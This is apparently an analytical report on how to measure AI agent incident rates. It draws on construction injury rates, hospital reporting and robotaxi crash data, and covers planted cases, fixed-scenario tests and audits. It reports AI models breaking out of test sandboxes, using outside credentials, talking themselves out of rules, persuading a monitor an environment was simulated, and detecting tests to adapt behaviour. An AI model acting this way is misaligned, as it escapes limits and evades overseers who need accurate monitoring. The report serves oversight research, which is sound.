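| 3 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 31% |

The count drops from eight to six between day 3 and day 5 because monitoring found one incident and the search found another on day 4. Nobody can know whether monitoring would have found the second incident on day 5, so the team leaves it out of the count from then on but still uses the fact that monitoring missed it for four days.

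By this estimate, monitoring detects about half of incidents within ten days and leaves almost a third undetected for at least 40 days. The six incidents that monitoring found took ten days on average to detect, but that average makes monitoring look much better because it excludes the incidents monitoring missed.

The curve never reaches zero, so it gives no overall mean, but it does give a mean up to a chosen limit. Based on the area under the curve, an incident goes unnoticed for an average of 37 of its first 90 days. One extreme case can't dominate this average, because no case counts for more than 90 days. With only ten incidents, though, the 95% confidence interval around the 31% is wide, running from about 6% to 62%.

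The search must not favor incidents that monitoring was about to find or would never have found. It must also catch nearly everything that monitoring missed, which is much harder. If monitoring and the search had both missed ten more incidents, the share still unnoticed after 40 days would be about 66% instead of 31%, and the team could not tell from its data.

Time to resolve is easier to handle because it is measured only for incidents that someone has already noticed. GitLab's targets leave out open incidents, but these would be censored observations and belong on the survival curve.

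### Counting by when an incident happened

Late discovery also makes the newest quarter's total too low if the team counts incidents by the quarter in which they happened. The newest year's total in the AIID is probably too low for the same reason. The team can correct for some of this with a table that sorts incidents by the quarter in which they happened and by how long they took to find. Insurers use the same method to estimate how many claims customers have yet to file. The figures here are invented and show the counts as of the end of the fourth quarter.

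| Quarter of occurrence | Found in the same quarter | One quarter later | Two later | Three later | Found so far | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 20 | 6 | 3 | | 29 | 31 |
| Third | 22 | 5 | | | 27 | 32 |
| Fourth | 18 | | | | 18 | 27 |

The team has found 18 incidents from the latest quarter, but it will probably find more in later searches. For the first three quarters together, it had found 62 incidents by the end of the quarter in which they happened and 78 by the end of the next one, or 1.26 times as many. The same calculation gives 1.12 for the quarter after that and 1.07 for the one after that. Multiplying 18 by all three gives about 27. The team might tell its board that incidents fell by 40% over the year, from 30 to 18, when the estimated fall is from 30 to 27, which could easily be chance.

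The projection assumes that the team keeps finding old incidents at the same pace, and a retrospective search breaks that assumption. If a one-off search in the fourth quarter found five more incidents from the first quarter, the last multiplier would rise from 1.07 to 1.25 and the fourth-quarter projection from 27 to 32, as if late discoveries on that scale happened every year. The team can avoid this by recording how it found each incident and keeping discoveries from one-off searches in a separate table.

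No adjustment can recover incidents that nobody ever finds. "Projected" here means found within four quarters. If about 30 incidents happen each quarter and the team eventually finds them all, the share still unnoticed falls from 34% at the end of the first quarter to 16%, 7% and finally zero over the next three. If 100 happen and the team never finds 70 of them, the share falls from 80% to 75%, 72% and finally 70%. Both cases would produce the same table, even though monitoring is far worse in the second.

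### Worse behavior or harder looking

Disclosures rose sharply between July and October 2026. AI models may have been behaving worse, or their developers may have been looking harder and publishing more of what they found.

Anthropic and OpenAI both began looking harder for incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had ended. In August it added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, and it extended its other monitoring to most internal use of agents. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It now requires them for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era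 of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had earlier started monitoring a model's whole run, after failures that its tests before deployment had not captured.

OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their publishing habits. In early September, OpenAI said the industry had no standards for when to report such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. Within weeks, OpenAI had its own reporting deadlines, and Anthropic had begun to publish reports on misbehavior between its regular reports. These changes alone would have raised the number of disclosures in September and October.

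Many of the new disclosures concerned incidents from the previous October, January or spring, which also fits this reading. If developers had been searching just as hard all along and models had suddenly become worse in September, most of the new disclosures would have concerned incidents from September.

The incidents did happen, so behavior may also have worsened. OpenAI has some evidence of this that better monitoring can't explain. After the break-in, its researchers reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. They found that as training went on, the model probed its surroundings more often and agents shared data without permission more often. The finding covers only one training run at one company.

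Anthropic's evidence points the other way. In a simulated copy of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on related tests, so a comparison that starts with it is likely to show improvement.

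Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company's six cases happened both because models had advanced faster than expected and because controls had been too weak to catch the behavior. This seems right, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Greater use of agents could also have raised the number of incidents.

To separate these explanations, a developer could randomly sample stored transcripts from every past month, apply the same monitor with the same settings to all of them, and divide each month's confirmed incidents by the number of runs sampled. If later runs have a higher incident rate, behavior got worse. If the rate stays flat while disclosures rise, the increase came from more searching or more use, and the total number of runs per month would show how much came from use.

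Incident rates can be compared only if they come from similar runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. The rate in Anthropic's own 141,006 runs was about 5,000 times lower. But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection. A developer that switched from one kind of test to the other would see an enormous change in its incident rate even if its models stayed the same.

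Even when the same monitor is used throughout, it may work better on some models than on others. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If newer models are more persuasive, the incident rate measured by an unchanged monitor will fall whether or not the models behave better. To check for this, people would need to read a sample of the transcripts that the monitor passed as well as those it flagged.

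Severe incidents are also too rare to measure with modest samples. Anthropic's first search found three in 141,006 runs. At that rate, a developer would need about two million runs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. Mild misbehavior is common enough to measure with far fewer runs. Anthropic used an AI classifier to search the training records of five models for cases where a model recognized a rule, talked itself out of following it and broke it. Late in training, the rate was between 2.0% and 2.7% for all five, with no clear trend from older models to newer ones, although they had not all trained on the same tasks. Mythos 5, the model whose break-in worried Anthropic most, had the lowest rate.

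## What other safety fields learned from their incident rates

Construction companies, hospitals and road-safety agencies have counted incidents for decades and have already faced many of the oversight team's problems. In construction, a well-defined injury rate proved too noisy for most of its uses. Hospitals found that their report counts depend heavily on who bothers to report. Crash rates for self-driving cars have worked much better, for reasons that are relevant to developing a similar rate for AI agents.

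### Injury rates in construction

For about 50 years, American companies have judged workplace safety mainly by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

TRIR = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours a year, so the TRIR is roughly the percentage of workers hurt in a year. An injury is recordable if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or leads to unconsciousness, days off work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Clients use the rate, often quoted to two decimal places, to choose contractors, and companies use it to evaluate managers.

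The TRIR has a legal definition and a measured denominator, which most counts of AI incidents lack. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) tested whether that is enough to make it a valid measure of safety performance. They used monthly records of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies over 15 years. They give the total as 3.26 trillion hours, which must be a mistake, because it would mean about 109 million people working full time throughout. If they meant billion, the companies had about 11,000 workers each on average, which is plausible.

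Their first method assumes that every hour of work carries the same tiny chance of injury. They used it to calculate which true injury rates are compatible with a company's record. The table shows their three invented companies.

| Company | Injuries | Hours worked | TRIR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 to 1,129 |
| B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
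| C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company B's observed injury rate is almost twice Company C's, but the difference could be due to chance. If both had the same true rate, B would still have at least seven of the two companies' 31 injuries about 13% of the time. Measuring a TRIR of 1.0 to within 0.05 takes about 300 million hours, or 150,000 people working for a year. By the same reasoning, the oversight team's 25 incidents a quarter are compatible with a long-run average of about 16 to 37.

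The second method makes no assumption about how injuries occur. The researchers fitted a model to each company's past TRIR and tested how well it predicted the rest of the record. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they call the TRIR "96% to 98% random". Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data.

That percentage is easy to misread, because a figure can be hard to predict exactly even when it isn't mostly due to chance. A company that expects 100 injuries has only about a 4% chance of having exactly 100, so even a prediction based on the true rate would usually miss. The test's severity depends on how close a prediction had to come, and the article leaves its technical details to a doctoral dissertation. The confidence intervals are better evidence. They show that most companies don't work enough hours for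 a year-to-year change to mean much.

### Do minor accidents predict deaths?

A noisy injury rate might still be worth tracking if fewer minor injuries meant fewer deaths. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, argued that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, and that all of them had the same causes. If he was right, a company could prevent deaths by preventing cuts and sprains. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it tracks harmless permission violations as a warning sign of serious break-ins.

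Hallowell and colleagues found no association between the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and deaths, and concluded that recordable injuries and deaths happen for different reasons. CU Boulder's *A life-saving mission*, a profile of the research alliance behind the study, adds that minor injuries in construction fell over the past decade while the rate of serious and fatal ones stagnated. If the ratio of minor injuries to serious and fatal ones were fixed, both would have fallen.

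Heinrich's defenders can reply that deaths are too rare for the study to have settled the matter. The article doesn't give the number of deaths, but other figures suggest a range. The *2022 safety summary* from CII, a construction research institute, gives its member companies a fatality rate of 0.99 in 2021, against 9.4 for the whole industry. If these are deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, as is usual, and the ten companies worked 3.26 billion hours, they had between 16 and 153 deaths. Those deaths fell across 1,800 company-months, nearly all of which must have had none, so a moderate association could easily have gone unnoticed.

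Underreporting of minor injuries is another possible explanation for the stagnating death rate, because companies can fail to record a sprain much more easily than a death. If they became less thorough about recording minor injuries, the recorded ratio of minor injuries to deaths would fall even if the true ratio didn't.

Neither argument rules out a weaker version of the claim, that minor and major accidents should rise and fall together when the same hazard causes both. A tool that falls from scaffolding may bruise someone or kill them, so near misses with falling tools are worth counting, but paper cuts in the site office don't help predict crane accidents. Some safety professionals now look for the dangerous hazards directly. ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast from an American professional society, recommends "high-energy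 control assessments", which focus on hazards with enough energy to cause severe harm and check whether the controls for them work.

### When the count becomes a target

The legal definition of a recordable injury leaves room for judgment. A safety director quoted by Construction Dive, a trade news site, gives the example of two workers who each close a hand in a door. One needs stitches, which makes the injury recordable, and the other gets a bruised finger, which doesn't count. Some cuts could heal with either stitches or a bandage, and a manager whose bonus depends on the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) has a reason to prefer the bandage.

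The consultancy Exponent (2023) lists under-reporting and "case management" among the problems with the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). Case management means overseeing an injured worker's treatment and return to work, which can help the worker but can also keep an injury just below the threshold for recording.

In 2013 an American court sentenced a former safety manager at the contractor Shaw Group to six and a half years in prison for falsifying injury records at nuclear plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. According to the US Department of Justice, the false records covered more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and Shaw Group had collected over $2.5 million in safety bonuses based on them. The case shows that a low injury rate can result from a bonus scheme, though one prosecution can't show how common such fraud is. An outsider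 who saw only the rate would have thought the sites were unusually safe.

An AI company that paid its oversight team for a low incident count would create the same incentive to underreport, with less risk of exposure. A worker with a broken arm knows about the injury and may complain, but when an agent misuses a password, the only evidence is a log that few people read.

### Why hospitals may want more reports

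Hospitals depend on staff to report incidents voluntarily. On the typical form, staff give basic clinical details and a short account of what happened (Vincent, 2007, *Incident reporting and patient safety*).

Voluntary reports miss most of the harm that patients suffer. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues searched the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals for signs of harm, such as the use of an antidote, and found 354 adverse events. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had captured four. When so few events are reported, a small change in reporting habits can hide a large change in safety. If harm to patients halved while staff went from reporting 1% of events to reporting 2%, the number of reports would stay the same.

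Reporting habits change for reasons unrelated to risk. New trainee doctors may report eagerly for a few months and then lose interest when nothing comes of their reports. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, points out that staff may also get used to a problem or stop noticing it. When reports fall, the hospital may be safer or its staff may have stopped noticing a problem, and the data don't show which.

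Kaveh Shojania, a physician who studies patient safety, says in an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government website, that none of the aggregate data from incident reporting is useful. He says doctors almost never file reports, so most come from nurses and sometimes pharmacists. A hospital's reports therefore leave out much of what its doctors see.

More reports can be a good sign, and fewer a bad one, because people report mistakes when they expect managers to act on the report and not to punish them. A hospital with many reports may be one where staff trust the system. Macrae accepts that higher reporting reflects a better safety culture, but he doesn't think hospitals should simply aim for more. If staff keep reporting the same kind of event, the hospital is learning little from their reports. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the health service's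 national system in England and Wales. Airline investigators worry that too many routine reports will bury the important ones.

A target can therefore distort the incident count in either direction. Engineers may fix problems quietly if the oversight team's managers want fewer incidents, or report trivial ones if the managers want more. Macrae also notes that airlines usually have an independent safety team run the reporting system. In many hospitals, staff report incidents to their own managers, which can filter out bad news. An engineer whose agent misbehaved would similarly be discouraged from reporting it if the report went to the manager who had approved the agent.

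These criticisms apply more to counting reports than to reading them. Macrae values reports as reasons to investigate, and welcomes the extra attention that publicizing a problem brings to it: "What makes for horrible statistics can make for wonderful learning." A published reply, *Opportunities for incident reporting*, argues that the reports themselves are more valuable than Macrae suggests. Its research group analyzed over 50,000 written reports from general practices and similar clinics to draw lessons from them. The reply agrees, though, that collecting more reports does not cure under-reporting.

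### RAND's calculation

Self-driving cars once looked like a hopeless case for incident rates. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organization, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that had no deaths at all would need

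3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

The death rate for human drivers isn't constant. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles during the pandemic, as people drove less but more dangerously. Measured against the higher rate, a fleet without deaths would need only about 220 million miles to show that it was safer than human drivers, even though its cars had not improved.

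The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about the distance in RAND's calculation. It still doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths, but it has far more miles than it needs to compare its cars with human drivers on more common outcomes.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate.

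| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The estimate has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which Waymo's cars already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles.

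Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but an independent study agrees. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that Waymo had to report almost any contact to federal regulators, while human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police.

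The researchers read the written accounts of 977 crashes and other incidents from all the companies that reported. They excluded some, such as those on private property, which left 736. For each one, they ignored the car's expensive sensors and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%, and 64 of those incidents involved a driverless Waymo.

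Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). The researchers had to judge subjectively which crashes to count, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

Waymo's record in Austin shows how unreliable a crash rate is when it is based on too little data. Waymo first had two qualifying crashes there in just over half a million miles, a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers. Two crashes are compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own comparison showed 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

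### Why the comparison works, and where it stops

A measure of exposure should account for where the miles are driven as well as how many there are. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that moved its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco would have a much higher crash rate even if they drove just as well. Waymo adjusts for location by giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

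The human baseline also needs care. American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles would distort the comparison more. Waymo notes that Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Abraham and colleagues compared their rate of 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles, drawn from news reports, with about 2.1 police-reported crashes. They warned that the two figures cover different kinds of events, but the units don't match either.

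Some of the remaining advantage arises because nobody was in the Waymo in almost half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole result, since airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries, and they don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo.

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles, so Waymo had a one-in-three chance of recording none even if its cars were no safer than human drivers. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. Even if Waymo's true rate were 80% lower than the human rate, a comparison over that distance would have only about a two-thirds chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

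Human drivers would have had one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo had one for every 61. Waymo had far fewer of both, which supports the weak version of Heinrich's claim, but the two did not fall in fixed proportion. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate, as Heinrich might have done, would therefore be unreliable. Here the drop in injury crashes understated the improvement in serious crashes, but in another system it could just as easily overstate it.

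Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo because other companies publish few or no mileage figures. Regulators also raised the property damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, so the number of reported incidents could fall with no change in how the cars drive. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS announcement of the study, calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system.

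### What an incident rate needs

Six conditions mostly explain why Waymo's crash rate is a stronger measure than those from construction and medicine, and AI agents meet few of these conditions today.

| Condition | Robotaxis | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is common enough | Injury crashes are, deaths are not | Mild rule-breaking is, break-ins are not |
| Nearly every case comes to light | Yes, for crashes with injuries | No |
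| Someone independent sets the definition | Federal regulators | Usually the developer |
| Exposure has comparable units | Miles on similar streets | Runs, which differ greatly in risk |
| A baseline exists | Human drivers in the same areas | No established one |
| The system stays the same for long enough | Partly, since Waymo combines software versions | Rarely |

Frequency is the easiest condition to meet. Mild rule-breaking occurred at a 2% rate in Anthropic's training records. At that rate, a developer would need about 2,300 runs from each of two models for an 80% chance of detecting that one broke rules half as often as the other. Detecting the same difference in break-ins would take about two million runs from each. But Claude Mythos 5 had a low rate of mild rule-breaking and still carried out a serious break-in, so a developer can't assume that a model with fewer small violations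 will have fewer large ones.

Developers can count agent runs as easily as Waymo counts miles, but they would have to adjust for the kind of run. Suppose agents cause four incidents per 1,000 runs when they have internet access and 0.5 when they don't. If the share of runs with access grows from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 1.2 to 2.6 per 1,000, although the agents behave as before. A developer could avoid this by publishing a rate for each kind of run, or by weighting the rates to a fixed mix, much as Waymo weights its human baseline by location.

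A baseline is harder to find for AI agents than for self-driving cars. Police crash records allow comparison with human drivers, but there are no equivalent public records of employees exceeding their computer permissions. Even if there were, doing better than humans might not be reassuring. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a car safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. For AI agents, the most practical baseline is probably the previous model on the same tasks under the same monitor. But developers replace models so often that there may be too few cases of a rare outcome to compare them. Waymo partly avoids this problem by combining miles from all its software versions, though the combined rate doesn't show whether the latest version is safer. Combining data from several AI models would be harder to justify, since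 they can behave very differently in the same test.

Wider use of agents will provide more data on how often incidents happen, but it won't help with incidents that nobody notices. A car crash leaves a damaged vehicle and often an angry driver, while the victims of a break-in by an AI agent may notice nothing. A million more runs would give a more precise rate of detected incidents, but the share that went undetected would be just as uncertain.

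## Tests and audits with a known denominator

An oversight team can investigate what share of incidents goes unnoticed without waiting for more incidents. It can plant problem cases and count how many its monitoring catches. It can put agents through a fixed set of scenarios and count how often they misbehave. It can also read a random sample of the activity that monitoring passed as clean. The team chooses how many cases, scenarios or samples to use, so it knows the denominator and can get a more precise answer by using more.

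These measures cover different parts of the recorded count. Planted cases measure the share of incidents noticed, fixed scenarios measure how often agents misbehave for a given exposure, and random audits measure what monitoring missed in real work.

### Planting known cases

In a seeded test, the team mixes known problem cases into ordinary activity. For example, it might add to the day's transcripts an invented record of an agent that copied customer data to an outside server. The result is

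catch rate = planted cases caught / planted cases

and with n planted cases, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / n)

Planting cases lets the team estimate its catch rate and the total number of real incidents, neither of which it can calculate from its log alone. Suppose it plants 200 cases and catches 40. Its catch rate is 20%, with an interval of about 14% to 26%. If the team noticed 50 real incidents in the same quarter, and real incidents are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 250 in total, with an interval of about 195 to 345.

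The formula fails when the team catches all or none of the planted cases. If the team catches all 50, the interval has zero width, even though 50 cases can't establish the miss rate exactly. The rule of three works better here and gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/50, or 6%, on the miss rate.

To compare two quarters, the team can use the earlier sample-size formula with p(1 − p) as the variance of a rate p:

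n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the hypothetical quarter with better detection and safer agents, the share of incidents the team noticed rose from 20% to 50%. The team couldn't tell from its log whether detection had improved or the agents had become more dangerous. Planting only 36 cases in each quarter would give it an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 30%, with the same probability would take about 290 cases per quarter.

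Planted cases also make detection easier to time, because the team knows exactly when each one began. A case that nobody notices within a month counts as a miss.

The test should continue until someone with the authority to act has decided that the planted case is real. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the flawed training environments that its automated monitors had flagged, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If a monitor flags 90% of planted cases and reviewers accept 70% of those flags, the program catches 63% of the planted cases.

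The team also needs to measure false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the 250 incidents in 100,000 runs and flags 1% of the clean runs. It raises 200 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in five flags out of six may start dismissing flags too quickly.

Testing with planted cases mainly takes people's time. If each case takes two hours to write, plant and follow up, 200 cases take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work. The team also has to keep planted cases away from real systems and out of its incident statistics.

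Real cases can replace invented ones if the team has enough of them. AISI tested a monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, then used it to count cheating attempts. AISI treats the count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. Cases that people can find by hand may also be easier than average for a monitor to catch, so the true miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

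Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had studied in depth to see whether its safeguards would have stopped them. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. These cases are as realistic as test cases can be, but there are only three. A filter that blocks only 37% of such incidents would still block all three about 5% of the time.

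### Running the same scenarios on every model

A fixed-scenario test puts each model in the same situations and counts how often the model takes a bad action. Exposure stays constant, so the rate can't change just because customers started giving agents riskier work.

In November 2026, Anthropic released results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the new Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The formula for comparing two rates gives the number of scenarios each comparison needs.

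| Comparison | Rates | Scenarios per model |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 | 39% and 3.3% | 17 |
| Opus 5.5 and an imaginary model half as likely to misbehave | 3.3% and 1.65% | 1,400 |
| Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 3.3% and 3.1% | 120,000 |

A small test can therefore show that Mythos 5 was much worse than Opus 5.5, but almost no developer could run a test large enough to show whether Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5. A developer that announced the change from 3.3% to 3.1% as progress would be claiming an improvement it could not distinguish from noise.

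These numbers are based on the assumptions that the published percentages are the true rates, that each model runs each scenario once, and that the result of one scenario doesn't affect the result of another. They also rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for small samples. With Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, each model would need about 21 scenarios instead of 17.

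The calculation also treats the two models' results as unrelated. If both models face the same scenarios and tend to fail on the same ones, the developer can compare them scenario by scenario and needs fewer scenarios. In the best case, Mythos 5.2 would fail only where Opus 5.5 also failed, and about 4,000 scenarios would be enough.

Repeating a few scenarios many times is a poor substitute for writing more scenarios. A developer that runs 100 scenarios 1,200 times each will know the failure rate on those 100 very precisely, but it will know much less about how the model behaves in different situations.

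The cost of testing depends on how long the agents work. If each scenario takes an hour, comparing two models on 17 scenarios takes 34 agent-hours, and comparing them on 120,000 takes 240,000. Realistic tasks can take much longer. Anthropic says each run in its four break-ins involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Auditing what monitoring passed

In a random audit, a reviewer reads a random sample of the activity that monitoring passed as clean. The share of bad cases in the sample estimates the share in everything that monitoring passed.

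Suppose the oversight team reads 3,000 transcripts from the quarter's 100,000 runs and finds six incidents that monitoring missed. That is 0.2% of the transcripts read, which implies about 200 missed incidents in the whole quarter. If monitoring caught 50, the estimated catch rate is 50/250, or 20%. The audit could easily have found three or ten missed incidents by chance, so the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 10% to 41%. The audit bases this estimate on real incidents, without planting any.

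If the audit finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For the team, that would mean at most about 100 missed incidents. But Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts with automated scans. If people had read a random 3,000 of those and found no bad cases, the same limit would mean that up to about 481,000 transcripts could still be bad.

If the readers recognize only half of the bad cases, the limit doubles to about 962,000. The sample must also come from a complete list of activity. Anthropic's first search in July missed a batch of transcripts, and an audit that used the same incomplete list would have missed it too.

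Random audits would have to be impractically large to find very rare incidents reliably. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs. An audit would have to cover about 167 million of 481 million transcripts, or 35%, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of seven bad ones. Milder problems can also be too rare for random audits. Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. An audit of 3,000 responses would have at most about a one-in-four chance of including one.

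An audit can learn more by sampling risky activity more heavily. Just under 2% of Anthropic's transcripts showed signs of internet access. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 60 of those, and if all 60 were clean, the upper limit on that group's rate would be 5%. If the auditors instead drew half of their sample from that group and all 1,500 transcripts were clean, the limit would fall to 0.2%. They would then have to weight the two groups by size to get an overall rate.

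A person would need 500 hours to read 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each. Using an AI reviewer would take less of people's time, but it may miss the same cases as the monitor if the two are similar. People should therefore also read some of the transcripts that the AI reviewer passes.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two searches of the same records:

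estimated total = found by one search × found by the other / found by both

Suppose a keyword search finds 30 incidents, an AI reviewer finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The keyword search found 12 of the reviewer's 20 incidents, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two searches found 38 different incidents, so both missed about 12. The 95% interval for the total runs from 38, the number already found, to about 61.

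The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that incidents found by one search are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Searches with similar tools usually violate this assumption because they find the same easy cases. In the next example, each search finds 80% of easy incidents and 10% of hard ones.

| | True number | Found by each search | Found by both, on average |
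|---|---|---|---|
| Easy incidents | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard incidents | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All incidents | 100 | 45 | 32.5 |

The estimate is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62, but the true total is 100. The large overlap comes almost entirely from the easy incidents, so it makes both searches look more thorough than they are. If neither search could find any hard incidents, the estimate would be 50, and the team would conclude that it had found nearly everything.

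Searches that specialize in different kinds of incidents cause the opposite error. A search of network records and a search for dishonest answers would find few of the same incidents, so the estimate would be too high.

For Anthropic's break-ins, the formula gives an estimated total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, with none unseen, because the larger search found only the four the company already knew about. But the search's designers knew about those four, so the two lists weren't independent.

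Capture-recapture requires a second full search, preferably by different people with different tools, and then matching the two lists. It also needs a reasonable overlap between the lists, because if only one incident is on both, a single extra match would halve the estimate.

### When a model suspects a test

The main objection to testing AI agents is that they may behave differently in tests than in real work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has observed similar awareness in its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness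 may be more common than the company believes.

Changes in test awareness can create a false trend in measured misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in half of the scenarios, its measured rate is 3%. Its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, which lowers the measured rate to about 1.2%. The developer would report that misbehavior had fallen by more than half, although both models would misbehave 5% of the time in real work that they recognized as real.

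Tests can also overstate how often a model would misbehave, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may think its actions can do no harm. This could have inflated the newer models' rate of about 30% in Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 break-in.

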